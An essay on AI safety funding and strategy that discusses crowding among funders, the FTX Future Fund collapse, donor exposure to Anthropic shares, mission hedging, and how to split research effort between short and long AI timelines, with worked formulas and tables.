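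Coefficient Giving expects to supply more than half of this year's money from the main AI safety funders, so smaller funders have good reason to pay attention to its choices. They would add more information if they wrote their assessments before learning its decision. Otherwise a project with five funders may have passed only one careful review.

Funders can see crowding before anyone else, because they read proposals long before the results appear. If 40 teams apply to build the same test, a funder could publish that number within days, and other teams could choose a different project. Announced grants are much less useful for this, since they show only what the funder liked and leave out everyone working on the problem with other money.

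### Forecasts and lists

Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, a website that collects predictions and scores them, come closest to a market's reward for dissent. One common rule gives each forecaster a penalty of

(probability given − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose most forecasters give an event an 80 percent chance and one gives it 30 percent. If it doesn't happen, their penalties are 0.64 and 0.09. If it does, they are 0.04 and 0.49. Forecasters who want the lowest expected penalty should state what they really believe, however unpopular it is.

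The reward for a correct forecast is often only points and a reputation, and it can take a long time to arrive. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2045 can show fairly soon that forecasts of 2028 were wrong, but has to wait almost two decades to show that 2045 was right. A forecast also doesn't measure how many people are already acting on it. An 80 percent chance of transformative AI by 2028 could be a good reason to write emergency plans if three people are writing them, but a poor one if 300 are.

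The wording of a question can make the answers measure how popular a view is instead of how likely it is to be true. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, describe AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid. It then reported the answers as probabilities. A forecaster who was certain of rapid progress, but expected a fifth of the panel to call it something else, would have answered 80 percent.

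Lists of who works on what, such as the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* and the funders' *Bulletin*, are the best direct evidence of crowding. They could avoid some of the waste described in *Leaning in crowded markets*, where each trader pays separately to find out about the others, because everyone in a field can use a list that is compiled once.

A low count of people working on a line of research can mean that it is neglected or that people have good reasons to avoid it. Lists of who is working on what also go out of date, and readers may all react to them in the same way. If a review reports that only three people work on a promising problem, thirty readers might each decide to join them. In a market, the price would rise as the first few bought in, which would discourage the rest. A list could do something similar if people registered their plans before starting and others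 checked it again before committing.

### Panic and dissent without a price

In August 2007, falling prices pushed some quant funds to sell. When researchers leave a line of work, no published price falls and pushes others to leave too, and those who stay still have their results, software and skills. The absence of a price therefore removes one cause of panic, but researchers could still change direction suddenly. Those who copied a few forecasters may have little evidence of their own for staying if those forecasters change their minds.

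It also removes a reward for dissent. A trader who thought in 2026 that short timelines were overrated could sell the 2028 contract at $80 and would know by the start of 2029 whether they had won. A researcher with the same opinion could choose a project that would be useful in 2045, but even if they were right, they might spend most of a career waiting for colleagues to value the work.

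## Can a research field be forced to abandon its bets?

Researchers may have to abandon a project when their funder runs out of money, even if the work is going well. This happened in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt and its charitable fund stopped paying grants. It could happen again if AI shares fall, because safety groups hope for large donations from people who own those shares. Researchers who leave by choice do much less damage to those who stay than a loss of funding does.

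### When colleagues leave

When quant funds sold their positions in August 2007, they pushed down the prices of stocks that other funds still held. Researchers who leave a field don't damage its finished work in this way. If half the people studying how to detect lies in AI models quit tomorrow, the existing detectors would be as reliable as before.

Unfinished work is more vulnerable to teams leaving. In Kitcher's model of critical mass, a research line achieves little until enough teams join, so losing teams can set it back. The table applies his formula to a line that needs ten teams to reach its full potential.

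| Teams left | Share of potential reached | Share per team |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 10% |
| 7 | 78% | 11% |
| 5 | 50% | 10% |
| 3 | 22% | 7% |

After three departures, each remaining team gets slightly more done than before. Teams become less productive than at the start only when fewer than five are left, and then each has a reason to leave too. Departures from a research line could therefore cause more departures, but only after about half the teams had gone. But the model assumes that all teams are interchangeable, and the damage would start sooner if the first team to leave maintained the software that everyone else used.

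### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund started in February 2022 as part of FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried's philanthropy. It supported work on humanity's long-term future, including AI safety and protection against pandemics. Fortune (2022) reported that the fund planned to give at least $100 million, and possibly $1 billion, in its first year, and that it said it had awarded $160 million by September 1.

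The FTX Future Fund's first public update described two main experiments, an open call for applications and *regranting*, which meant giving other people budgets to hand out. Regranting brought in more opinions about what to fund, but every budget depended on the same fortune.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, and the Future Fund's team announced its resignation the same day. The team warned of "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor", as quoted in The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from customers, and a jury convicted him the following year. The fund's collapse had nothing to do with the quality of the research or with AI timelines.

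Some grantees never got their money. Others had been paid but feared that FTX's new managers would demand the money back for creditors. Some researchers tried to repay their grants before anyone could order them to, according to a summary from the American Bankruptcy Institute. A demand for money that a laboratory has already spent on salaries is the closest research equivalent to a margin call. However, repaying a grant doesn't make another laboratory's results less valuable.

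The direct loss to AI safety was much smaller than the headline total. The New York Times counted more than $530 million that FTX had given or promised to over 70 AI-related organizations, but $500 million of that was for a stake in Anthropic. The other organizations shared about $30 million, or roughly $400,000 each on average.

Grantees with other income could carry on. When another foundation linked to Bankman-Fried put its April 2023 and April 2024 payments to ProPublica on hold, the news organization's leaders told staff they would use other money to continue the work. A small research group with only one funder would have had no other money to use.

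### How far other funders filled the gap

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had no money in FTX. It invited applications from Future Fund grantees working on AI risk, biosecurity and related community-building, including those who wanted to set aside money they had received so they could return it.

Some research did continue. Open Philanthropy gave the University of Maryland $350,000 over three years for Tom Goldstein's work on how neural networks handle cases they weren't trained on. It also gave a total of $753,162 to help individual grantees change careers, which supported some people but didn't necessarily save their projects. These figures leave out other grants to organizations, so they don't show how much of the funding gap Open Philanthropy filled.

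The collapse also affected people who had never applied to the Future Fund. Open Philanthropy expected more applicants, and said it would have to raise its standards and fund a smaller percentage of projects. Suppose funders A and B each support 50 equally good projects at $1 million apiece, and A collapses. If B keeps the same budget and picks the best 50 of all 100 projects, about 25 of its original projects will lose their grants.

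This resembles the way losses spread among funds in 2007, except that the funds sold whatever was easiest to sell, while B can drop its weakest projects. The field also recovered, with organizations known for AI safety nearly tripling their staff between 2022 and 2025, although they might have grown faster without the collapse.

### Donations that depend on Anthropic's share price

The Future Fund's money came from cryptocurrency. Much of the money that charities now expect is in AI shares, especially those of Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026 at $83 a share and a value of about $1.5 trillion (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The table values its charitable commitments at the November 23 closing price of $87.64.

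| Source | Approximate value | When the money could move |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | No timetable |
| Employees' pledged shares and the company's matching gifts | $70 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| The seven founders' pledges | $118 billion | Some from spring 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

Anthropic's founders have pledged 80 percent of their shares, but the company's filing calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders haven't decided when to give or to whom. In October the pledged shares were worth about $79 billion at the price private investors had last paid (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). Less than a month later, the same shares were worth $112 billion at the listing price.

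A $1 change in Anthropic's share price changes the combined value of these commitments by about $3 billion. Between the opening trade on November 19 and the close on November 23, the commitments lost about $71 billion on paper.

Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) mentions large donations to traditional nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups, such as workers affected by AI. It says the company does AI safety research internally because that research also has commercial value. Employees may prefer to support global health or animal welfare. Even so, 1 percent of the total would be $2.6 billion, more than the main safety funders will give this year.

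Existing donors have ties to AI companies too. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's two main donors, co-founded Facebook and invested early in Anthropic. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly its stake in OpenAI. Together, Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation expect to provide about 70 percent of the main funders' total in 2026. The field's exposure to AI shares is lower than that, perhaps by a lot, because Moskovitz and Tuna also have other assets.

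### What longer timelines could do to the field

Suppose new evidence convinces most people that transformative AI is fifteen years away instead of two. Several things could then go wrong at once:

1. AI shares fall because investors must wait longer for profits. An investor who wants 10 percent a year would pay about $83 today for $100 in two years, but only $24 for $100 in fifteen.
2. Donors who give shares have less to give, and some wait for the price to recover.
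3. Projects that depended on short timelines lose much of their usefulness.
4. Politicians and other donors trust the field less because they remember its forecasts.

Anthropic's shares could be especially sensitive to such news. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and says it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. He puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If progress slowed, many of those bills could come due before the company had the revenue to pay them.

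A funder might try to protect itself by giving half its money to research that would be useful on longer timelines. In this scenario that research would become more valuable, but the funder might no longer be able to pay for it. Funding different kinds of research doesn't help much with a funding shock if all the money comes from AI shares.

This is mainly a case of common losses, since the same news causes all four problems and nobody has to leave for the others to suffer. How quickly an organization must cut back depends on its reserves:

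months it can continue without income = reserves / monthly spending

An organization with $6 million in reserves that spends $500,000 a month can last a year. If it doubles its spending because it expects donations from Anthropic employees in the spring, it can last only six months. Hiring ahead of expected donations therefore has some of the danger of financial leverage, even without a loan. But if the organization waits to hire, the donations might arrive before anyone is ready to use them.

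### Mission hedging

Some donors hold AI shares as a form of *mission hedging*, which means investing in assets that gain value when the problem a donor cares about becomes more urgent. If AI advances quickly, the shares may rise, so the donors have more money when safety work is most needed. They have less money if AI advances slowly, but the field then has more time.

For example, suppose a donor has $100 million and thinks fast and slow progress are equally likely.

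| Investment | Value if AI advances fast | Value if AI advances slowly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversified fund | $120 million | $120 million | $120 million |
| AI shares | $200 million | $40 million | $120 million |

The AI shares and the diversified fund return the same amount of money on average. But if that money does three times as much good when AI advances fast as when it advances slowly, the AI shares are worth a third more to the donor than the fund. If the reverse is true, they are worth a third less.

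The second case becomes more likely as more donors hold AI shares and mission hedging itself becomes crowded. These donors would all have plenty of money if AI advanced fast and little if it advanced slowly, so each remaining dollar would be more valuable in the slow case. A donor with other investments could then do a lot of good by keeping them.

The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund has a similar pattern built in. Anthropic's board may give the fund another 2 percent of the company for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the listing price. If the shares rose by half from $83 and the board added the full 2 percent, the fund's stake would grow from about $70 billion to about $148 billion.

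Donors also have to spend the money in time. Lifland and colleagues think AI could surpass the best human researchers in 2027, but Anthropic's founders may have to keep many of their shares until November of that year. Donations can then sit in *donor-advised funds*, which are accounts from which donors recommend grants to charities, and which have no minimum yearly payout. If researchers need the money in early 2027, grants that reach them in 2029 will be too late.

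Putting everything in AI shares is also risky for a donor with a long horizon. Large swings reduce long-run growth, because an investor who loses 50 percent needs a gain of 100 percent to recover. A common approximation is

long-run growth rate = average yearly return − (standard deviation)² / 2

where the standard deviation measures how much returns vary from year to year. Suppose both investments have an average yearly return of 6.1 percent, but the standard deviation is 15 percent for the whole market and 30 percent for AI shares. The market would then grow by about 5 percent a year, and the AI shares by only 1.6 percent.

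Critics also see a conflict of interest. A donor who would lose billions if governments slowed AI development may be reluctant to fund people who campaign for a slowdown. Moving the shares to a charity removes the personal profit, but the charity would still have more to give away if AI companies prospered. But a donor who sells AI shares early might miss most of the gains if AI becomes very powerful. Mission hedging makes the most sense for donors who can sell and spend quickly, have other assets, and are willing to support work that could hurt the companies they own.

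### When shares fall but timelines don't change

Mission hedging fails if AI shares fall while AI keeps advancing, as happened in July 2026. The AI Futures Project's timelines were slightly shorter in August than before the crash. In October, fears of higher interest rates brought AI shares down again. Aschenbrenner wrote in a November letter that potential returns were the highest since his fund began, according to 黃 (2026), in *季虧65%仍喊多 AI股神信件點名輸家*.

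A single company's shares are an even less reliable hedge. On November 23, Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive and the Nasdaq index rose about 6 percent, but Anthropic's shares fell 1.4 percent. AI could advance rapidly while a competitor earns the profits or new laws limit what Anthropic can sell. Donors who hold Anthropic shares would then have less money even though safety work had become more urgent.

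Donors can wait for prices to recover only if the organizations they support have enough reserves to wait too.

### When a predicted year passes

A field can also lose support because people stop believing its warnings. In Forethought's article on broad timelines, Ord warns that if someone names a year and it passes without incident, people may dismiss the forecaster and the wider community. He expects some of this in 2027. Many news outlets reported the scenario *AI 2027* as a precise prediction, though it was meant to illustrate one possibility.

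Even a good forecast can look like a failure. Ord reproduces a forecast by Kokotajlo in which 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top experts at almost all mental work, but the chance of this happening by the end of that year was only 27 percent. If those odds were exactly right, there would be a 73 percent chance of 2028 passing without it. Ord suspects that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining.

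The damage from a missed forecast could build up over many years. Ord imagines a 2035 without transformative AI in which people working on catastrophic risks have lost much of their influence. Researchers who never gave a date could lose influence too. He therefore recommends more care with statements that would discredit the field if transformative AI takes longer to arrive.

A wide range of dates is safer for a forecaster's reputation but may be a less effective warning. Ord expects many government ministers to respond to uncertainty by choosing whichever date suits them. Keeping quiet about early dates would also have been a mistake recently, since Todd found that most forecasters underestimated AI progress.

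Ord's warning about 2027 is still a prediction because the year hasn't started, and *AI 2027* may turn out to be roughly right. A fall in share prices could also damage the field's reputation, even if AI systems were still improving, because people might decide that safety researchers had fallen for the same bubble as investors.

### Lost money, time and knowledge

Some losses from a funding shock are more permanent than others. If a funder collapses halfway through a three-year project, another funder can replace the money, and the project may hardly suffer if this happens before the next salaries are due.

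Time lost to a funding gap can't be recovered. A team that needs a year to find new funding loses half of the remaining time if transformative AI is two years away, but only 5 percent if it is twenty years away. An interruption therefore hurts projects that bet on short timelines most, although a safety project with a longer horizon may have more trouble finding a donor willing to wait.

When a research project's funding ends, only some of its knowledge is lost. Published results and shared software survive, but the team may never have written down which experiments failed or how to run its code. Its members take much of that knowledge with them when they move to other jobs. A few months of emergency pay could give them time to write it up, even if nobody can afford to finish the project.

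Citadel could take over most of Situational Awareness's public portfolio overnight, but a new funder can't do the same with a half-finished research project if the people who understand it have left.

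## How should effort be divided between short and long timelines?

A field that is unsure when transformative AI will arrive should usually prepare for both early and late dates, because the tenth team preparing for one date tends to add less than the first team preparing for another. The best split depends on how likely each date is, how much good the work would do, and whether work aimed at one date stays useful if the other is right. Investors also spread their money, but mostly to reduce risk.

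### The dispute over the finance comparison

In an essay on AI safety and complex systems, a group of safety researchers argued that a field shouldn't put everything into the option with the highest expected value, because if that option fails, the whole field fails. They pointed out that investors already know this. Their example was *reinforcement learning*, in which an AI system learns by trial and error from rewards. Safety researchers had put a very large share of their effort into it, while the wider field was making faster progress with other kinds of deep learning.

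Neel Nanda replied that the comparison with investing is mistaken. Investors accept a lower average return to reduce variance, but safety researchers want to lower the probability of a catastrophe, and variance doesn't matter for that.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent. One project would certainly cut it to 9 percent. Another has an even chance of cutting it to 8 percent or doing nothing. The overall risk is 9 percent with either project, so there is no reason to prefer the safer one. By contrast, an investor offered a sure $1 million or an even chance of $2 million or nothing would usually take the sure million, because the second million would improve their life less than the first.

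Nanda is right about variance, but there are other reasons to spread effort. In the earlier example of ten teams, moving five to a second line raised the chance of solving the problem, so even a funder who didn't mind risk would favor it. The move helped because extra teams on the first line added little and the two lines depended on different assumptions. Nanda himself listed diminishing returns and what each person is good at among the things that should decide how a field divides its people.

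### Working out the split

Suppose again that short timelines have a probability of 30 percent and an impact leverage of 3, which gives them a score of 0.9, compared with 0.7 for longer timelines. If every dollar does as much good as the one before it, the whole budget should go to short timelines, because each dollar does more good there.

In most fields, early dollars do more good than later ones. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* explains why returns to a research field are often roughly *logarithmic*, meaning that each doubling of total effort adds about the same benefit. For example, a field might have ten problems that each take about a month to solve, ten that take about ten months and ten that take about a hundred. Each batch of ten takes about ten times as much work as the one before, but adds no more benefit if the hard problems are no more valuable than the easy ones.

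If x is the share of the budget that goes to short timelines, the total value with logarithmic returns is

0.9 × ln(x) + 0.7 × ln(1 − x)

plus a constant. The next dollar is then worth 0.9/x on short timelines and 0.7/(1 − x) on longer ones. The best split makes these equal, since otherwise moving a dollar would help:

x = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) = 56 percent

So each scenario gets a share of the budget proportional to its probability times its impact leverage. In the next table, one input changes at a time, and impact leverage on longer timelines stays at 1.

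| Probability of short timelines | Impact leverage on short timelines | Share for short timelines, constant returns | Share for short timelines, logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 | 100% | 56% |
| 20% | 3 | 0% | 43% |
| 50% | 3 | 100% | 75% |
| 30% | 1 | 0% | 30% |
| 30% | 2 | 0% | 46% |
| 30% | 5 | 100% | 68% |

A small change of opinion can move the whole budget between short-timeline and long-timeline work if returns are constant, but only part of it if returns are logarithmic. The difference matters because the field's best-known forecasters revised their timelines several times in 2026.

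The split also depends on how fast returns fall. With logarithmic returns, doubling the effort halves the value of the next dollar. In the original example, the best share for short timelines would be 93 percent if doubling the effort reduced that value by only 7 percent, and 53 percent if it reduced the value by three-quarters.

Cotton-Barratt warns that the logarithmic rule can break down near the beginning or end of a field, or when one discovery is worth far more than the rest. The rule also doesn't describe research lines that need a critical mass of teams.

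The formula gives a target for the whole field, but a single donor should look at what everyone else is funding. If 70 percent of the field's money already goes to short timelines, the next dollar is worth about 1.3 (0.9/0.7) on short timelines and about 2.3 (0.7/0.3) on longer ones. A small donor should then give everything to longer timelines, even though the field as a whole should spend slightly more on short ones.

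People often count the neglect of short timelines twice. A common reason for giving short timelines high impact leverage is that few people are working on them, but the formula already values the next dollar more where less money has gone. An impact leverage of 3 should therefore mean that a dollar spent on short timelines does three times as much good as one spent on long timelines when both have received the same amount of work.

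### The case for short timelines

If AI transforms the world in 2028, only people working now can prepare for it, but if that happens in 2045, many others, including people now in school, will have had time to help. This is probably the best reason for today's researchers to prioritize preparing for early dates.

Suppose impact leverage is the same in both scenarios, so that 30 percent of today's budget would go to short timelines. If AI arrives late, future researchers will also work on the longer-timelines problem. If they will do as much work as today's entire budget can buy, the best share for short timelines rises to 60 percent. If they will do twice that much, it rises to 90 percent.

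Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, made this argument when few people expected AI soon. He compared scenarios in which human-level AI arrived within 20 years with scenarios in which it took 20 to 70 years. His first model multiplies three ratios, using the middle estimates from a handful of colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute:

- Early AI was 0.22 times as likely as later AI.
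- Work done now was 1.5 times as well aimed at the early problem, since people could picture it more clearly.
- The later problem would eventually receive 10 times as much work.

The product is 3.3, so an extra unit of work on early AI was worth about three times as much as one on later AI.

But work done now can also attract future researchers. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes that someone who increases the work done so far on a problem by 1 percent also increases all future work on it by 1 percent. Under that assumption, work on later AI is about one and a half times as valuable as work on earlier AI. He thought the truth lay somewhere between the models. His colleagues' guesses about how much more work the later problem would receive ranged from 1.4 to 30 times, which is enough to change the first model's result from about 0.5 to about 10.

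Near-term problems are also easier to work on because they are more concrete. A researcher preparing for 2028 can make a good guess about which companies will build the most powerful systems, how those systems will work and who will be in government, which is harder to do for 2045.

The risk may also be concentrated in short timelines. Delaney notes in *What timelines to act on* that people who think the overall risk is low may believe that most of it comes from AI arriving unusually soon. For example, if short timelines are 30 percent likely and the chance of an AI takeover is 20 percent on short timelines and 2 percent on longer ones, short timelines account for about four-fifths of the total risk.

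Delaney points out that people who think the risk is very high may reach the opposite conclusion. If an early AI takeover is almost certain whatever anyone does, extra work will probably do more good on longer timelines, where the outcome is still open. Overall, Delaney finds the reasons for focusing on short timelines a bit stronger, and suggests planning for AI to arrive on the date by which you think it has a 30 percent chance of arriving, instead of the usual 50 percent.

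### Does the work transfer?

In a comment on Ord's article about broad timelines, safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he expects work aimed at short timelines to remain fairly useful, and to do little harm, if AI takes longer. He thinks work aimed at longer timelines usually helps less if AI arrives early.

Transfer can change the best split more than any plausible change in the probabilities could. The next table uses the original example with logarithmic returns. A transfer of 25 percent means that $100 of work aimed at one scenario does as much good in the other as $25 aimed directly at it.

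| Transfer from short to longer timelines | Transfer from longer to short timelines | Best share for short timelines |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 56% |
| 25% | None | 75% |
| 44% or more | None | 100% |
| None | 25% | 42% |
| 25% | 25% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 69% |

Suppose work aimed at short timelines keeps a little under half its value if advanced AI arrives late, while work aimed at long timelines is worth nothing if AI arrives early. The field should then put everything into short timelines, even though they are only 30 percent likely, because that work also provides a good deal of protection if AI arrives late.

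Nobody has measured how much safety work transfers, but evaluators should be able to get a rough idea by sampling projects from 2021 that dealt with the AI models of that time and checking how many of the results, tools and teams are still useful. Transfer probably varies widely. A team that learns to investigate AI systems can investigate the next generation, while a detailed emergency plan for 2028 may be out of date by 2030. Forethought warns that some long-timelines work needs to start now, because nobody can make up for lost years later.

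Research suited to long timelines may also be useful if timelines are short. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a 2025 essay, argues that people should continue research they have no hope of finishing before powerful AI arrives, because AI systems could take it over. A partly developed theory would help people tell those systems what to work on, so they could rely less on the systems' own judgment.

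One reader expected AI companies to keep most of their computing power for their own research, so a neglected theory would make no progress unless company leaders believed in it. Another replied that if even one leading company kept selling access to its models, outside researchers could continue the work. A third thought short timelines still made long-term research perhaps ten times less useful, and worried that a mistaken theory could mislead the AI researchers.

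The objection about trust is harder to answer, because people would be relying on AI systems to finish the research meant to make AI trustworthy. This matters less when people can check the result, as with a mathematical proof, than when they have to judge whether a theory describes real AI systems. Some foundational research may therefore be a better bet than it looks if timelines are short, but this reasoning doesn't apply much to slow work that depends on people, such as building an institution or negotiating a treaty.

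### How much is it worth to prevent a takeover?

William MacAskill and Mia Taylor wrote Forethought's January 2026 note on short timelines, which adds a factor that most discussions leave out. The value of preventing an AI takeover depends on how good the future would be afterwards. They write the benefit as

reduction in the chance of takeover × value of the future without a takeover

If someone prevents a takeover in 2027 and a small group of people then seizes permanent control, much of the benefit is lost. For work that improves the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, the two parts switch roles:

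improvement in the future without a takeover × chance of avoiding a takeover

MacAskill and Taylor each estimated the value of the future by giving probabilities for four things going well, assuming no takeover. Each probability also assumes that the earlier steps in the table went well, so multiplying them gives a rough score for the future. The dates are when AI fully automates AI research.

| | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
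|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people end up controlling nearly everything: avoided | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80% / 87% / 80% |
| Other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics: avoided | 97% / 96% / 95% | 99% / 97% / 96% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 20% / 14% |
| Those people think their values through and cooperate well | 50% / 55% / 40% | 35% / 42% / 40% |
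| Published score for the future | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

Both get their highest score for 2035. They worry that if AI comes in 2027, progress will be so sudden that a few people can seize power. If it comes in 2045, they think China is more likely to be in the lead, and that this makes extreme concentration of power more likely. Taylor's published score of 0.14 for 2045 seems to be a small error, since the four estimates behind it multiply to 0.16, but correcting it doesn't change the ranking.

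Preventing a takeover is worth 1.29 times as much in 2035 as in 2027 on Taylor's figures, and 1.54 times as much on MacAskill's. Leaving aside how likely each scenario is, a researcher who could cut the risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario should prefer the 2027 scenario only if they could cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points there.

If the impact leverage of 3 in the original example meant only that work on short timelines reduces risk three times as much, dividing it by 1.29 or 1.54 would lower the best share for short timelines from 56 percent to 50 or 46 percent. Both shares are still much higher than the 30 percent probability of short timelines alone would suggest.

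MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers who can start now probably reduce takeover risk the most by preparing for early AI. Funders may do more good by preparing for dates closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two and they may later be able to pay for large numbers of AI workers to do safety research. For work that improves the future in ways other than preventing takeover, MacAskill and Taylor tentatively favor preparing for 2045, since they expect humanity to have a better chance of avoiding takeover if it has more time to prepare.

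Their advice for funders has become more relevant since January because the end of 2027 is now about a year away. New donors can still help existing teams expand quickly, but a new organization may need most of that year to hire people.

The numbers are much weaker than the reasoning behind them. MacAskill and Taylor call several of their estimates guesses that they can't fully explain, and write that on another day their estimates could have put short timelines first. They had expected the future to look best on long timelines until they thought more about China. They also didn't quantify how much people can reduce takeover risk in each scenario, which could easily matter more. Even a difference much smaller than the tenfold one in Cotton-Barratt's first model would outweigh a factor of 1.29 or 1.54.

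In his reply, Greenblatt says he is most sympathetic to the argument that a large share of effort should go to improving the future beyond preventing AI takeover, and that effort spent on this work has more impact on longer timelines. He currently accepts neither claim, but is very uncertain about both. A funder who cares mainly about preventing takeover has less reason to favor longer timelines than one who also worries about who will hold power afterwards.

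### Work that takes years to pay off

In a March 2026 Forethought article on broad timelines, Ord worries that safety researchers are neglecting projects that need five years or more, such as writing books, building movements, training students and rising to senior positions in government.

Ord uses his own book-writing as an example. He thinks a book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and reach enough readers to have a real effect, and he sees about a 20 percent chance of transformative AI within that time. The book would then come too late, so its expected value is about 80 percent of what it would otherwise be. He had once assumed there wasn't enough time for another book after *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on threats to humanity's future, but now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

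A slow project is still the better choice if its benefit, when it arrives in time, is more than

1 / (1 − chance that AI arrives first)

times the benefit of the quick alternative.

| Chance that AI arrives before the project pays off | How many times better the slow project must be |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 5 |
| 95% | 20 |

Ord's 20 percent is lower than some recent forecasts. Greenblatt gave full automation of AI research a 50 percent chance within five years. On that estimate, a five-year project would need to be twice as good to compensate, but it could still be worthwhile. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) summarizes Ord's view that a loss of 20 or even 50 percent matters little for a project that would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good.

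Some slow projects have grown that much. Ord and MacAskill started Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to donate much of their income to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people have joined. But Ord's examples are mostly successes. Many new organizations close and most books have little influence, so someone choosing a slow project should estimate its impact from the average result of similar projects, including failures.

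The best reply to Ord is that a quick project may do more good now than later. Ord accepts this. He expects AI safety to become less neglected, and says this change can matter more than the risk that a slow project finishes too late.

Multiplier's *Timelines to what?*, an essay in a Coefficient Giving newsletter, gives a numerical example of this problem, in which a student could spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy and then have 40 percent more impact each year until 2036. The essay focuses on when people will make the most important decisions about AI, adjusted for how much a person's work could affect those decisions.

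| Period | Share of important decisions | Impact leverage | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033 to 2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Without the adjustment, the degree is worth it, because the student misses the 15 percent of decisions made before 2029 but gains 18 points by having 40 percent more impact on the next 45 percent. With the adjustment, the student loses 44 points and gains about 17, so the degree would have to roughly double their yearly impact to make up for the loss.

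The figure of 3 is little more than a guess, adapted from answers to a somewhat different question in a 2024 survey at Coefficient Giving, and the essay says it could be completely wrong. The shares of important decisions come from a conversation with Greenblatt, so the example isn't independent support for Greenblatt's view. But it shows how someone can accept a wide range of dates, as Ord recommends, and still decide to work on short timelines.

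Ord and the Multiplier essay disagree less than it may seem. A tenfold improvement could easily justify missing two important years, but a 40 percent improvement isn't enough. A student with an ordinary offer from a graduate program and a good job offer in AI policy should probably take the job. Someone with a rare chance to start a research institute should probably start it, unless almost certain that AI will come first.

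Fear of regret can put people off work aimed at either short or long timelines. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt thought it might discourage people from preparing for early AI, because they wouldn't want to spend twenty years on something that would look silly if AI came late. Ord now sees people avoiding long projects because they would feel foolish if AI suddenly made their work obsolete. A sensible bet can still lose, so neither fear is a good guide to how to divide effort.

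Ord would prefer researchers to specialize rather than each divide their time between preparing for AI in 2028 and in 2045, as long as somebody is working on each plausible date. Delaney similarly suggests that people at leading AI companies should focus on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones, even if both groups agree about when AI will arrive.

### What funders can borrow from investors

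Investors spread their own money so that no single loss ruins them. A safety funder has less reason to care whether its own grants succeed, as long as somebody solves the problem, so it can leave a promising line of research entirely to other funders and put all its money into one they have neglected. But it can still adapt some of the methods investors use to track risk.

Viktoriya Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, argued that teams should start from different assumptions so that some of those assumptions would turn out to be right. She was mainly concerned with how closely future AI would resemble current systems. She thought the controversial mathematical work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was valuable partly because no other group relied on the same combination of assumptions.

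Once a funder has listed each project's assumptions, as in the test described earlier, it can add up the money that relies on each one. Here is an invented budget of $100 million:

| Grant | Amount | Needs AI to arrive before 2030 | Needs future AI to resemble today's | Needs AI companies to use the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of current models | $40 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Interpretability | $25 million | No | Yes | Yes |
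| Theory | $20 million | No | No | Yes |
| Training researchers | $15 million | No | No | No |
| Total that depends on the assumption | | $40 million | $65 million | $85 million |

This funder has bet more than twice as much on the cooperation of AI companies as on short timelines, though the timelines bet might worry it more. It might protect itself better by funding research that governments could use without the companies' help than by funding more work for 2045.

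A reader of Delaney's essay suggested a similar table with projects in the rows, arrival dates in the columns and a rough rating of impact leverage in each cell. Projects that rate well in every column would suit a funder with no firm opinion about timelines. Adding all funders' current spending to each cell would also show which good opportunities are underfunded.

**Estimating how much effort a line of research can absorb.** An investor who knows what a share is worth can tell when to stop buying. Funders of AI safety research have no such number, but they can ask teams what they would do with another $1 million and with another $10 million. If the second answer is mostly a larger version of the first, or the team can't find enough good people to hire, the line may be unable to absorb much more effort.

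Counting the people already working in an area isn't enough to judge whether it needs more. *tlevin's Quick takes* suggests looking at what existing projects have missed and whether a newcomer could improve them. A busy area may still have plenty of easy work left, and its popularity is some evidence that progress is possible. Another forum user disagrees and still considers neglect a strong sign that extra work will be valuable. A headcount is useful because it is easy to collect, but a funder learns more from a list of unfinished work.

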